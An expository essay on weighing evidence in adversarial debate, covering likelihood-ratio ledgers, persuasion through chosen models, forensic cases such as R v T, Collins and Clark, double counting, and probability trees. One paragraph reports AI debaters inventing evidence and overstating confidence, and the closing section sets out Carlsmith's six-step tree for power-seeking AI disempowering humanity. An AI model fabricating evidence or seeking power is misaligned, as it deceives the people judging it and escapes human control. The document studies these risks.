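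The geometric mean weights both sides equally, but it still rewards exaggeration. Suppose the second debater thinks the ratio is about 20 but could be anywhere from 2 to 200. If it admits this uncertainty and gives its best estimate of 20, the result is 447, compared with 141 if it confidently states 2. Being honest therefore makes the result 3.2 times more favorable to its opponent. Giving more weight to the debater with the narrower range would make this worse, because nothing penalizes a debater for claiming a narrow range.

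A better rule has the judge write down an estimate first and then adopt whichever debater's figure is closer to it on a log scale. If the judge's estimate is 50, the debater who claimed 10,000 is off by a factor of 200 and loses to the one who claimed 20, who is off by a factor of 2.5. The first debater could have won with 120. Labour arbitrators call this rule final-offer arbitration, and it makes exaggeration risky. However, it works well only if the judge knows something about the subject, because it draws both debaters towards what they expect the judge to think.

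### Caps, data and rulings

A cap limits how much any single entry can count. With a cap of 100, the dispute above becomes 100 against 2, and the geometric mean falls to 14. But a cap also understates evidence that really is strong. Suppose the customer phones the bank to say she didn't make the payment, which happens after 50% of fraudulent payments and 0.01% of honest ones. The ratio is 5,000, so the call alone should raise the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 83%. With the cap, the probability reaches only 9%. A debater can also get around a cap by splitting one strong fact into two entries.

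A cap is easier to defend if it is based on how often the evidence itself is wrong. ENFSI notes that the usual probability of a chance DNA match doesn't account for laboratory errors. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, the ratio can't exceed 1,000, even if only one person in a billion has the profile. A debater who claims a ratio of 10,000 should likewise have to show that false reports of that kind are rarer than 1 in 10,000. This sets a different limit for each item of evidence and allows a high ratio for strong evidence from a reliable source.

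The organisers could instead require data for every percentage. This prevents invented figures but works poorly with small samples. If none of 200 honest payments went to a certain shop, the raw ratio for a payment to that shop is infinite. But the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so if 60% of fraudulent payments went there, the ratio could be as low as 40. Requiring the debater to use the less favourable end of the range is sensible, though it understates good evidence when records are few.

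A strict data requirement also excludes evidence on which nobody has collected data. Leaving an item out is equivalent to giving it a ratio of 1, which may be further from the truth than an expert's rough estimate. ENFSI prefers published data but allows scientists to rely on documented experience if they can justify it. They must still express the probability as a number, because words like "rare" are too vague.

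Having the judge rule on every disputed entry avoids both automatic averaging and blanket exclusions. The judge should rule on the two percentages separately, since people can often check a frequency more easily than a ratio, though this doubles the number of rulings. Small percentages need particular care because the difference between 0.1% and 1% may seem trivial to a judge but changes the posterior odds by a factor of ten. Without records, the judge may anchor on the debaters' figures or prefer the figure with the better explanation.

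### Why the best-fitting explanation may be wrong

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse an audience that chooses between explanations in this way. The persuader can't hide or change the data, which everyone already knows. Instead, he proposes a likelihood function, which states how probable those data would be in each possible state of the world. The audience gives each proposal a score for fit:

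fit = sum over the states of (prior probability of the state × probability of the data in that state)

It adopts the proposal with the best fit and then applies Bayes' rule correctly. All the manipulation therefore takes place in the likelihoods.

In one of their examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In the true model, every company had the same unknown chance of success, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. That gives the next company a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants investment proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. The observed sequence has a probability of 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the false one, so the audience adopts the false one. The persuader succeeds because he chose the break point after seeing the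 results.

The fit requirement does impose a limit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker trying to sell an investment fund to Pat, who believes that 20% of such funds are good. Pat also believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year. This fund had high returns, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises Pat's probability that it is good to 43%. If the broker claims that only good funds have high returns, the fit is 20%, worse than the 35% for Pat's own view, and Pat rejects the claim as too good to be true. The broker can achieve at most a ratio of 5.3 and a probability of 57%. In general, a proposal that fits better than the audience's existing view cannot raise a state's probability above its prior divided by the fit of the existing view.

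This limit gives no protection in the bank example. Payments that show all three signs are so rare that the true percentages have a fit of only 0.039%. Suppose a debater claims that every fraudulent payment shows all three signs and no honest payment does. The fit of this claim is the prior probability of fraud, about 0.1%, which is more than twice as good. An audience that considers only this payment would adopt the false claim and become certain of fraud. The bank's records immediately refute the claim, because they contain 300 honest payments with all three signs for every million honest payments.

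Competition doesn't solve the problem. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if two persuaders want opposite conclusions and the audience will consider any likelihood function, the audience ends up back at its prior. A persuader can always beat an informative model with one in which the data were certain to occur whatever the truth is. That model fits the data perfectly, and its likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged. In their courtroom example, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without the evidence that was open to interpretation. In the bank example, the probability of fraud would return to 0.1%, which favors the debater defending the payment.

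Even an honest persuader may do better with a false model. In the entrepreneur example, one false model leads to the correct estimate of 57% and fits the data 29 times better than the true model. If the audience will consider any model, an opponent can raise the estimate to 99% when the persuader uses the true model, but only to 76% when the persuader uses the false one.

These results depend on several assumptions, which fit a debate judge to different degrees:

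- *The audience can't think of its own explanations.* This is plausible for a judge who knows much less than the debaters.
- *The audience judges explanations only by fit.* This describes a judge who asks which ledger explains the evidence better. It doesn't describe one who checks each percentage against other cases.
- *The audience ignores the fact that persuaders chose their explanations after seeing the data.* Sealed ledgers don't help here, because both debaters already know the evidence when they write them. Pre-assessment does help.
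- *The persuader can't change the prior.* Debaters can dispute the prior, so in this respect a judge may be worse off than the audience in the model.

The audience also ignores the persuaders' motives, but dropping this assumption changes less than one might expect, because an audience that demands a better fit from biased persuaders becomes less responsive to all data, including data that should change its mind. Requiring persuaders to speak before the audience sees the data isn't a complete solution either. In follow-up work, Aina studies persuaders who speak first but can offer several models at once, so a different model may seem convincing for each possible result. Pre-assessment should therefore require a single set of percentages that covers all possible findings and adds up to 100% under each hypothesis.

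Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar theoretical result for AI debaters in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. Their ideal judge adds up the log likelihood ratios of the debaters' messages. They show that competition alone doesn't guarantee that the messages carry any information, so in the worst case the judge gains nothing from the debate. This is compatible with experiments in which debate helps. In their tests on finding mistakes in AI answers, competing debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. For four of the six pairs of models, debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone.

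### The shoe prints in R v T

The strongest objections to numerical ratios have come from courts. In R v T (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales overturned a murder conviction that rested partly on shoe prints. The expert had testified to "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's Nike trainers made the marks. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains that he reached this phrase by multiplying four likelihood ratios, which he gave in neither his report nor his trial testimony.

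The expert gave the sole pattern a ratio of 5, because 20% of the shoes examined by his laboratory service had it. He gave wear a ratio of 2. According to the Open University, the damage on the shoes didn't correspond to the marks, which should have counted in T's favour, but the expert gave it a ratio of exactly 1. The product of the four ratios was about 100, which implies a ratio of about 10 for shoe size.

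Under cross-examination, the expert gave figures that implied much stronger evidence. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this pattern, about 3% of them in T's size, and British shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes over seven years. Although the periods differ, these figures allow a rough comparison:

| Feature | Ratio in the expert's calculation | Ratio implied by the sales figures |
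|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 5 | 380 |
| Size | about 10 | 33 |
| Wear | 2 | 2 |
| Damage | 1 | 1 |
| Product | about 100 | about 25,000 |

The gap comes from the rival hypothesis, that somebody else left the marks. That person could be assumed to have worn a typical British sports shoe or the kind of shoe that reaches a forensic laboratory. The expert assumed the second, which was far more favourable to T. But the jury heard the sales figures and never saw the calculation, so it couldn't know that the two differed by a factor of about 250.

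The court criticised the hidden reasoning and the quality of the data. Even the sales figures omitted counterfeit shoes and one large retailer. The court concluded that experts should not use likelihood ratios for shoe prints, and should limit them to DNA and perhaps other fields with a firm statistical base. In some cases an expert might say only that the shoe "could have made" the mark, while in others experience might justify a more definite opinion.

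Redmayne and colleagues welcome the demand for transparency but reject the ban. "Could have made" is true of any shoe that hasn't been ruled out, and a jury may take it to mean "probably made". They cite the case of Barry George, whose pocket contained a particle of firearm residue. Experts later concluded that the particle was equally probable whether or not he had fired the gun, a ratio of 1, so telling the jury that it "could have come" from the shooting would have been misleading. Separate numbers also let a second expert check each step, as happened in T's case. This seems the better argument, because the court could criticise the 20% and the missing data only after the calculation had come to light.

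Later practice has mostly moved towards likelihood ratios, though not always numerical ones. *R v South*, a 2011 case described in *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), indicates that an expert may give the verbal equivalent of a ratio without calling it "scientific". The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that nearly sixty European laboratories are working towards the ratio-based approach, which the institute has used since 2010. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator now expects experts who compare two propositions to typically express their conclusions as a numerical or descriptive likelihood ratio.

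Words are unsuitable for a ledger unless each has a fixed numerical value. On an illustrative scale from ENFSI, "moderate support" covers ratios from 10 to 100, so three independent items with moderate support could have a combined ratio anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000. With the bank's prior, the probability of fraud could then be anywhere from 50% to 99.9%.

### Whose ratio goes into the formula

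Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raise a more basic objection. Bayes' rule tells a person how to combine their own prior with their own likelihood ratio. In court, the proposal is usually this:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

They argue that Bayesian decision theory doesn't support substituting the expert's likelihood ratio for the juror's own. A juror might consider different scenarios from the expert, weight them differently or use another statistical model, and any of these can change the ratio. Listing the expert's assumptions doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show how much the ratio would change under other reasonable assumptions.

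Lund and Iyer demonstrate this with glass from a broken window. The evidence is the refractive index (how strongly the glass bends light) of ten fragments from the window and five found on a suspect. The ratio depends on how much the index varies within one window and between windows. They used measurements from 2,269 pieces of glass and from 49 places on a single window, then tried many statistical distributions that passed a standard test of consistency with those data. The ratio changed substantially between distributions. They recommend reporting the range of ratios under several sets of assumptions, from the most restrictive to the least. They expect the range to be narrow enough for some DNA evidence, where the sample is large and comes from few people.

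Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, reply that the objection misunderstands the method. They say everyone already agrees that the decision maker should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration. That answers the charge that jurors must adopt the expert's number, but it leaves open how a juror with no statistical training should consider it. An expert is useful partly because the juror couldn't produce a good ratio alone.

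A debate judge is in the same position, except that the debaters have a stake in the answer. When the judge rules on an entry after hearing both sides, the ratio can reasonably be called the judge's own. But entries the debaters agree on go into the formula without a ruling, so the objection applies fully to them. The judge could at least ask for the reasoning behind any undisputed ratio large enough to change the decision.

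Ranges also help the judge decide which ratios need a ruling. Suppose reasonable assumptions put the likelihood ratio for the new device between 10 and 30, the unfamiliar location between 3 and 6, and the unusual amount between 2 and 4. The probability of fraud is 6% using all the low figures and 42% using all the high ones. Both are below the bank's 50% threshold, so none of the three ratios needs a ruling. If the threshold were 30%, a ruling could change the decision, and the judge should start with the device because it has the widest range.

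## Evidence that is not independent

Multiplying separate ratios is only correct for conditionally independent items. When items are dependent, the error often favours the debater who lists more evidence.

### Plain and conditional independence

Two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, are independent in the plain sense if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Conditional independence requires this separately among the cases where the hypothesis H holds and among those where its rival holds. For H, the condition is:

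P(E2 | H and E1) = P(E2 | H)

Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, warn that people often confuse the two properties. Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose the bank keeps a training file with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments. As before, 60% of the fraudulent payments come from a new device and 50% from an unfamiliar location, compared with 3% and 10% of the honest ones, and the two signs are conditionally independent. Payments from an unfamiliar location make up 30% of the whole file but 48% of the payments from a new device, because most payments from a new device are fraudulent. The signs are therefore dependent across the whole file, but multiplying their ratios is still correct because they are independent within each group.

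Multiplying likelihood ratios can also understate the evidence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the hypothesis is that they land the same way up. The tosses are independent in the plain sense, and a head on either coin has a likelihood ratio of 1. Two heads prove the hypothesis, yet the product of the two ratios is still 1. Pollock, in *Joint Probabilities*, describes the general difficulty: people often know how probable a conclusion is given each source separately, but the probability calculus cannot determine from this how probable it is given all the sources together.

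### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the correct calculation whether or not the evidence is independent. For three pieces of evidence, it is:

P(E1, E2 and E3 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H and E1) × P(E3 | H, E1 and E2)

Dividing this by the same expression for the rival hypothesis gives the ratio for all the evidence:

combined ratio = ratio of E1 × ratio of E2 given E1 × ratio of E3 given E1 and E2

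The correction for customers who replace a lost phone while travelling, which lowered the probability of fraud from 23% to 10.7%, applies this rule. Half of fraudulent payments come from an unfamiliar location whether or not the device is new, but among honest payments from a new device the share is 25% rather than 10%. Given a new device, the likelihood ratio for the location is therefore 50 / 25, or 2. In every million payments, 90 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones still show all three signs, but the number of honest ones that do rises from 300 to 750.

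The order of the entries affects the individual ratios but not their product. If the location comes first, its ratio is 5, and the device's ratio given the location is 60 / 7.5, or 8. The product is 40 either way. The location therefore has no single ratio until the ledger specifies which entries come before it.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. If thieves with a new device usually work from abroad, perhaps 80% of their payments come from an unfamiliar location. The location's likelihood ratio given the device is then 80 / 25, or 3.2, and the probability of fraud is 16%. A debater accused of double counting can reply with this kind of claim, so the judge needs the conditional percentage under both hypotheses. Schum and Martin give an example from a murder trial in which one witness's report makes another's more valuable. The first witness reports finding the defendant's revolver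 beside the body in the defendant's apartment, and the second reports hearing a revolver shot that seemed to come from the apartment's window.

### Several reports of one fact

Two witnesses who report the same fact don't give conditionally independent evidence, even if they have never spoken to each other. Suppose a customer is at home during 80% of fraudulent payments made abroad with her card and 10% of honest ones (a relative may be using the card). A neighbour reports that she was at home during one such payment. Neighbours say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% when it is false. The report's likelihood ratio is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.1.

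For a second neighbour, Schum and Martin derive a formula that takes the first report into account. If the second neighbour's reliability doesn't depend on the first neighbour or on whether the payment was fraudulent, it simplifies to:

ratio of the second report = (a × (h − f) + f) / (b × (h − f) + f)

Here a is the probability that the customer was at home, given fraud and the first report, and b is the same probability given an honest payment. The neighbour's rates of true and false reports are h and f. In the example, a is 97% and b is 50%, so the second report has a ratio of about 1.8. The two reports have a combined ratio of 7.2, whereas squaring 4.1 gives about 17.

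Reports from more neighbours can never raise the combined likelihood ratio above 8, because even certainty that the customer was at home would give a ratio of only 80 / 10. Multiplying 4.1 by itself for each neighbour exceeds that limit with two neighbours and reaches about 69 with three. If the second neighbour only repeated what the first said, the second report would have a ratio of 1.

### How a manipulator can use dependence

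Errors that all favour one side grow quickly as the ledger gets longer. Overstating ten ratios by 50% each multiplies the odds by about 58, and overstating 20 multiplies them by about 3,300. If all 20 items are irrelevant, each ratio should be 1, but stating each as 1.5 turns the bank's prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%.

A debater can create errors in the same direction without misstating any frequency, for example by splitting the new device into three entries. The bank has never seen the device (a ratio of 20), the browser settings are unfamiliar (15), and there is no saved login (10). Each ratio could be correct alone, but a new device always has unfamiliar settings and no saved login, so the second and third entries should have ratios of 1 given the first. Multiplying all three ratios gives 3,000 instead of 20, which puts the probability of fraud at 75% instead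 of 2% before the debater has mentioned the location or the amount.

A longer list of evidence may look more careful to a judge, but it also gives the opponent much more to check. Twenty entries make 190 pairs to check for dependence, and a twenty-first entry adds 20 more. Even checking every pair isn't enough, because three items can be dependent as a group when no two of them are.

Each added sign also leaves the bank with far fewer records to estimate from. Of a million honest payments, 7,500 come from both a new device and an unfamiliar location. If each further sign appears in a tenth of those that remain, about eight payments show the first five signs. The bank would have to use those eight to estimate how often honest payments with the first five signs also show the sixth. If the opponent has to prove that items of evidence are dependent, a debater can win by choosing items that nobody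 has measured together, which may be all of them when the debate is about a one-off event.

### Whether people notice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people correct for repeated information when they know exactly how it arises. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could work out the other three estimates from these averages, so both groups should have given the same answers.

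In one task, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those messages gives 9.88 instead of 7.75, because A's estimate of 12 counts too heavily. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. Everyone had first passed a quiz that required them to calculate such messages, so they understood how the computers produced them.

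Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale where 0 means a full correction for the repetition and 1 means none. Most people in the second group were near one end or the other. Its median was 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the first group, and tripling the payments barely changed it. They also ran variants of the four-computer task in which the median was lower, at 0.24 and 0.39, so there is more certainty that the effect exists than about how large it is.

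Neglect also depended on the number of messages. With only two computers and one averaged message, median neglect fell to zero. With two computers but more messages based on them, it rose to 0.25, although the necessary arithmetic was the same. This result is the most relevant to a split entry, because more messages made people worse at noticing a repetition they could otherwise correct. In another variant, each person worked with both the repeated and the unrepeated information, and most answered correctly. A judge might similarly benefit from seeing two versions of a ledger, one that lists the suspect items separately and one that combines them.

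Earlier experiments gave people more help. *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978) describes a 1966 study by Schum in which participants drew conclusions from six data sources. In some conditions, two pairs of sources were dependent. Participants knew which sources might be dependent and tallied how often data from those sources occurred together. On average, their answers fitted a Bayesian model that allowed for the dependence much better than one that ignored it, though individuals' rankings matched the better model only moderately (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65).

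In a 1968 follow-up by Schum, Southard and Wombolt, judgements were close to correct with six items of evidence but much too cautious with 12 or 18. Fischer and colleagues point out that these studies left out the hardest part, which is finding the dependence between items. In a debate, one side also has a reason to hide that dependence.

### Double counting in legal evidence

Schum and Martin's own experiment resembles a ledger more closely. Over five and a half weeks, 20 students at Rice University evaluated written testimony in 12 invented criminal cases, each with four to six main items of testimony. They judged every case in three ways:

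- They gave one likelihood ratio for all the evidence.
- They gave one ratio for each main item, which the researchers multiplied.
- They estimated the separate probabilities behind each ratio, such as how likely a witness would be to report an event if it had happened and if it hadn't. The researchers then calculated the ratio.

In four instances, two apparently equally credible witnesses said the same thing. Schum and Martin compared the weight students gave the second witness with the weight they gave the first. When students stated a ratio for each item, the slope relating the two weights ranged from 0.84 to 1.16, where 1 means equal weight, so they counted the same testimony twice almost in full. When they estimated the separate probabilities instead, the slope fell to between 0.17 and 0.66. For testimony about different but overlapping facts, the slope ranged from 0.78 to 1.11 when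 students stated ratios and from 0.19 to 0.27 when they estimated the separate probabilities.

Students also mishandled contradictions. In 57 of 120 judgements of a second witness who contradicted the first, students stated a ratio that gave the second witness no weight or counted the testimony in the same direction as the first witness's. In those cases, the ratios calculated from the students' own detailed estimates pointed the opposite way.

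The students were told to recall earlier testimony when a new item was linked to it. Asking a judge for "the ratio given the first item" may therefore produce the same ratio as asking without that condition. Asking for the underlying percentages seems to work better, but it takes far more effort because each student had to make 332 detailed estimates. Those estimates were also less consistent across students for the overlapping testimony, and the sample was only 20 students. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured the consistency of each student's judgments rather than their accuracy.

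### Collins and Clark

Two criminal trials show what can happen when a court hears a product without evidence of independence. In *People v. Collins*, a robbery case from Los Angeles, witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description. The prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to explain the multiplication rule, then suggested these frequencies:

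| Feature | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Blonde woman | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| Product | 1 in 12 million |

The features overlap. Men with beards usually also have moustaches. If nine in ten do, the factor for the moustache should be 9 in 10 once the beard is counted, not 1 in 4, and the product becomes about 1 in 3.3 million. The last row also partly repeats information about the couple's race from the rows for the man and the woman.

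The California Supreme Court overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction in 1968. It objected that the prosecution had no evidence for the frequencies or for their independence, and that it had treated the product as the chance that the couple were innocent. Even accepting the figure of 1 in 12 million, the court calculated a chance of more than 40% that at least one other couple in the area fitted the description.

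Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998. At her 1999 murder trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of a cot death (a sudden infant death with no known cause) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the risk is the same in a family that has already had a cot death, but brothers share genes and a home. The second factor should have been the risk in families that have already lost a child this way. If that risk were ten times as high, the answer would be about 1 in 7.3 million.

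That would still have sounded damning, because the calculation also gave the probability of the deaths under only one hypothesis. A mother murdering two of her babies is also extremely rare, and a likelihood ratio has to compare the two probabilities. The jury convicted Clark. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results, but it also criticised the use of the statistic. A ledger that required a percentage under each hypothesis would have exposed the missing comparison, but it would have exposed the squaring only if the entry for the second death had required the risk given the first.

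### What the remedies cost

Organisers can guard against double counting in several ways, but most also weaken independent evidence. The table shows the effect of each remedy on the bank's three signs. The first column of results covers the case where the location's ratio falls to 2 once the device is known, and the second covers the case where all three signs are independent.

| Rule | Probability of fraud if the location depends on the device | Probability of fraud if all three signs are independent |
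|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10.7% | 23% |
| Multiply the separate ratios | 23% | 23% |
| Conditional ratios, with good data | 10.7% | 23% |
| One entry per source, if all three signs come from one log | 2% | 2% |
| Burden of proof on whoever multiplies, if nobody has data | 2% | 2% |
| Square root of every ratio after the first | 7% | 7% |

Conditional ratios are the only remedy here that is right in both cases, but they need more data. Suppose the bank checks 10,000 honest payments and finds that 10% come from an unfamiliar location, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Only about 300 of those payments come from a new device, so the margin for the share of those that also come from an unfamiliar location is about 3.4 points. Even if the signs are independent, the location's ratio could be from 3.7 to 7.6, and a rule that takes the less favourable end would cut it from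 5 to 3.7.

Allowing one entry per source works well when several web pages repeat the same report, and grouping by source clearly improved LEAP's calibration. It works badly when one source contains several separate facts. The bank's transaction log records the device, the location and the amount, so keeping only the strongest of these facts would discard a combined ratio of 15 if all three are independent. The rule has the reverse problem when two newspapers rely on the same press agency, because they look like two sources. Grouping items that share a cause and measuring them together works better. The bank could make the device and the location a single entry, with a ratio of 40 if they are dependent or 100 if they aren't. This loses no information when the bank has joint records, and it prevents debaters from splitting the entry.

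Without joint records, one side must bear the burden of proof on whether items are independent. If the opponent bears it, 20 versions of one finding can count as 20 findings. If the debater who multiplies the ratios bears it, every item after the first counts as 1 until that debater shows it adds something. But 20 independent items with ratios of 1.5 have a combined ratio of about 3,300, and this rule would reduce it to 1.5. It would also let an opponent block good evidence just by suggesting a possible connection. A fairer rule would require the opponent to name a specific common cause, such as a replaced phone, before the burden shifts to the debater who wants to multiply. This is still harder for an opponent who knows less about the subject.

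Discounting later entries requires no data. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* gives some theoretical support for it by showing that the value each further source adds can fall very rapidly when sources are positively dependent. But a fixed discount applies to new facts as well as repeated ones. Taking the square root changes the location's ratio from 5 to 2.2, close to the correct 2, but also cuts the amount's ratio from 3 to 1.7, although the amount is independent evidence. The result also depends on the order of the entries. If the amount comes first and the device and location are discounted, the probability of fraud is 3% instead of 7%, so the organisers would have to fix the order before the debate. The discount also doesn't stop a determined manipulator. If 20 ratios are each overstated by half, it reduces the total error from a factor of about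 3,300 to about 70, and a debater who knows the rule can cancel the discount by squaring the later ratios.

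## Probability trees

The ledger is for weighing evidence about a single claim. Other questions, such as whether the bank will lose money on the suspicious payment, depend on a series of events. Suppose the bank must refund the customer if the payment is fraudulent or goes to the wrong account, and takes a loss if it can't get the money back. The bank then loses money through fraud only if the payment is fraudulent, the bank releases it, and the money can't be recovered.

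Each probability in a tree is conditional on the earlier steps in its path, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path. Adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in the same outcome gives the probability of that outcome.

| Path | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, released, not recovered | 23% × 50% × 80% | 9.2% | Loss |
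| Fraudulent, released, recovered | 23% × 50% × 20% | 2.3% | No loss |
| Fraudulent, stopped | 23% × 50% | 11.5% | No loss |
| Honest, wrong account, not recovered | 77% × 2% × 50% | 0.8% | Loss |
| Honest, wrong account, recovered | 77% × 2% × 50% | 0.8% | No loss |
| Honest, right account | 77% × 98% | 75.5% | No loss |

The bank has a 10% chance of losing money (9.2% + 0.8%).

The tree needs no likelihood ratios, but its probabilities still have to reflect the evidence about the payment. Here the 23% comes from the ledger. A debater who states that figure without a ledger is weighing the device, the location and the amount by impression, and can neglect the base rate again. Some steps of a tree may therefore need their own ledgers.

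A probability tree blocks the conjunction effect, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. In the Linda experiment, for example, people rated "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". The tree multiplies the probabilities of the steps, and none can be above 100%, so adding a step can't raise the product. But a vivid story may still persuade the judge to accept a high number at every step.

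### What the author of the tree controls

A debater can change the result just by changing the number of steps. Suppose the debater who denies that the bank will lose money splits "the bank releases the payment" into four steps: the filter passes it, a clerk approves it, the customer misses a warning message, and nobody cancels the transfer in time. A probability of 75% for each step may sound reasonable, but the product is 32% instead of 50%, which lowers the chance of a loss from 10% to 6.6%. To match the original 50%, the four steps would have to average about 84%.

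The author can also leave out routes to the outcome. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. One group of experienced mechanics saw seven main branches, including "all other problems", and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. Another group saw a version with three of the branches missing. Those mechanics should have counted all the breakdowns from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they put too few there.

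Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, say this pruning bias arises partly because people don't think of the missing problems and partly because they are unsure which category covers them. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. A debate judge, who probably knows less than the debaters, is likely to do worse.

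Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a longer list that also named appendicitis and two infections. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list, but on the long list it and the three added diagnoses received 69% in total. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, so leaving out three diagnoses nearly doubled its probability.

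In a debate, the opponent has a reason to name the missing routes, but naming more possibilities can cause the opposite error. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert doctors about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death later within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival beyond ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

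Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains both results by treating a judged probability as a comparison between descriptions:

judged probability = support for the hypothesis / (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

Unpacking a description, which means listing the possibilities it covers, usually raises its support, so a debater can change a judge's probabilities without adding evidence. Suppose a judge's support is 2 for fraud and 6 for an honest payment, which makes the probability of fraud 25%. If one debater lists ways a payment can be innocent and raises the support for an honest payment to 10, the probability of fraud falls to 17%. If instead the other debater lists kinds of fraud and doubles the support for fraud, the probability rises to 40%.

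Tversky and Koehler tested whether people overestimate a possibility because they take its mention as a hint that it is likely. They asked each participant what percentage of couples have a number of children equal to the last digit of their own phone number. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though nobody could mistake that digit for a hint.

The way branches are grouped can affect the probabilities people assign, even when one person assigns them all and makes them add up to one. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes that people start by giving every branch the same probability and then adjust too little. Its five studies found that knowledge of the subject reduced this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous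 Variables* models such a judgement as a weighted mix of a person's actual belief and an equal division among the branches.

Suppose the judge's actual belief in fraud is 23% and the equal division has a weight of one quarter. The judge's answer then depends on the branches:

| Branches in the tree | Equal share for fraud | Judged probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud; honest payment | 50% | 30% |
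| Fraud; four kinds of honest payment | 20% | 22% |
| Four kinds of fraud; honest payment | 80% | 37% |

Wording alone can suggest a grouping. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, people chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a named company's shares rose the most among 30. 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two outcomes (the company would come first or it wouldn't), compared with 11% when it suggested 30 possible winners. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 people and reproduced only some of the results, so the effect of wording is less certain than the effect of leaving branches out.

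### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known tree in the debate about AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.

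The last column of the table gives the probabilities that Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assigned to the same steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
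| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |
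| Product | 5.1% | | 69% |

Carlsmith's published total of about 5% is therefore arithmetically correct. He said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps. He also warned that his numbers were unstable. Low and high estimates for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

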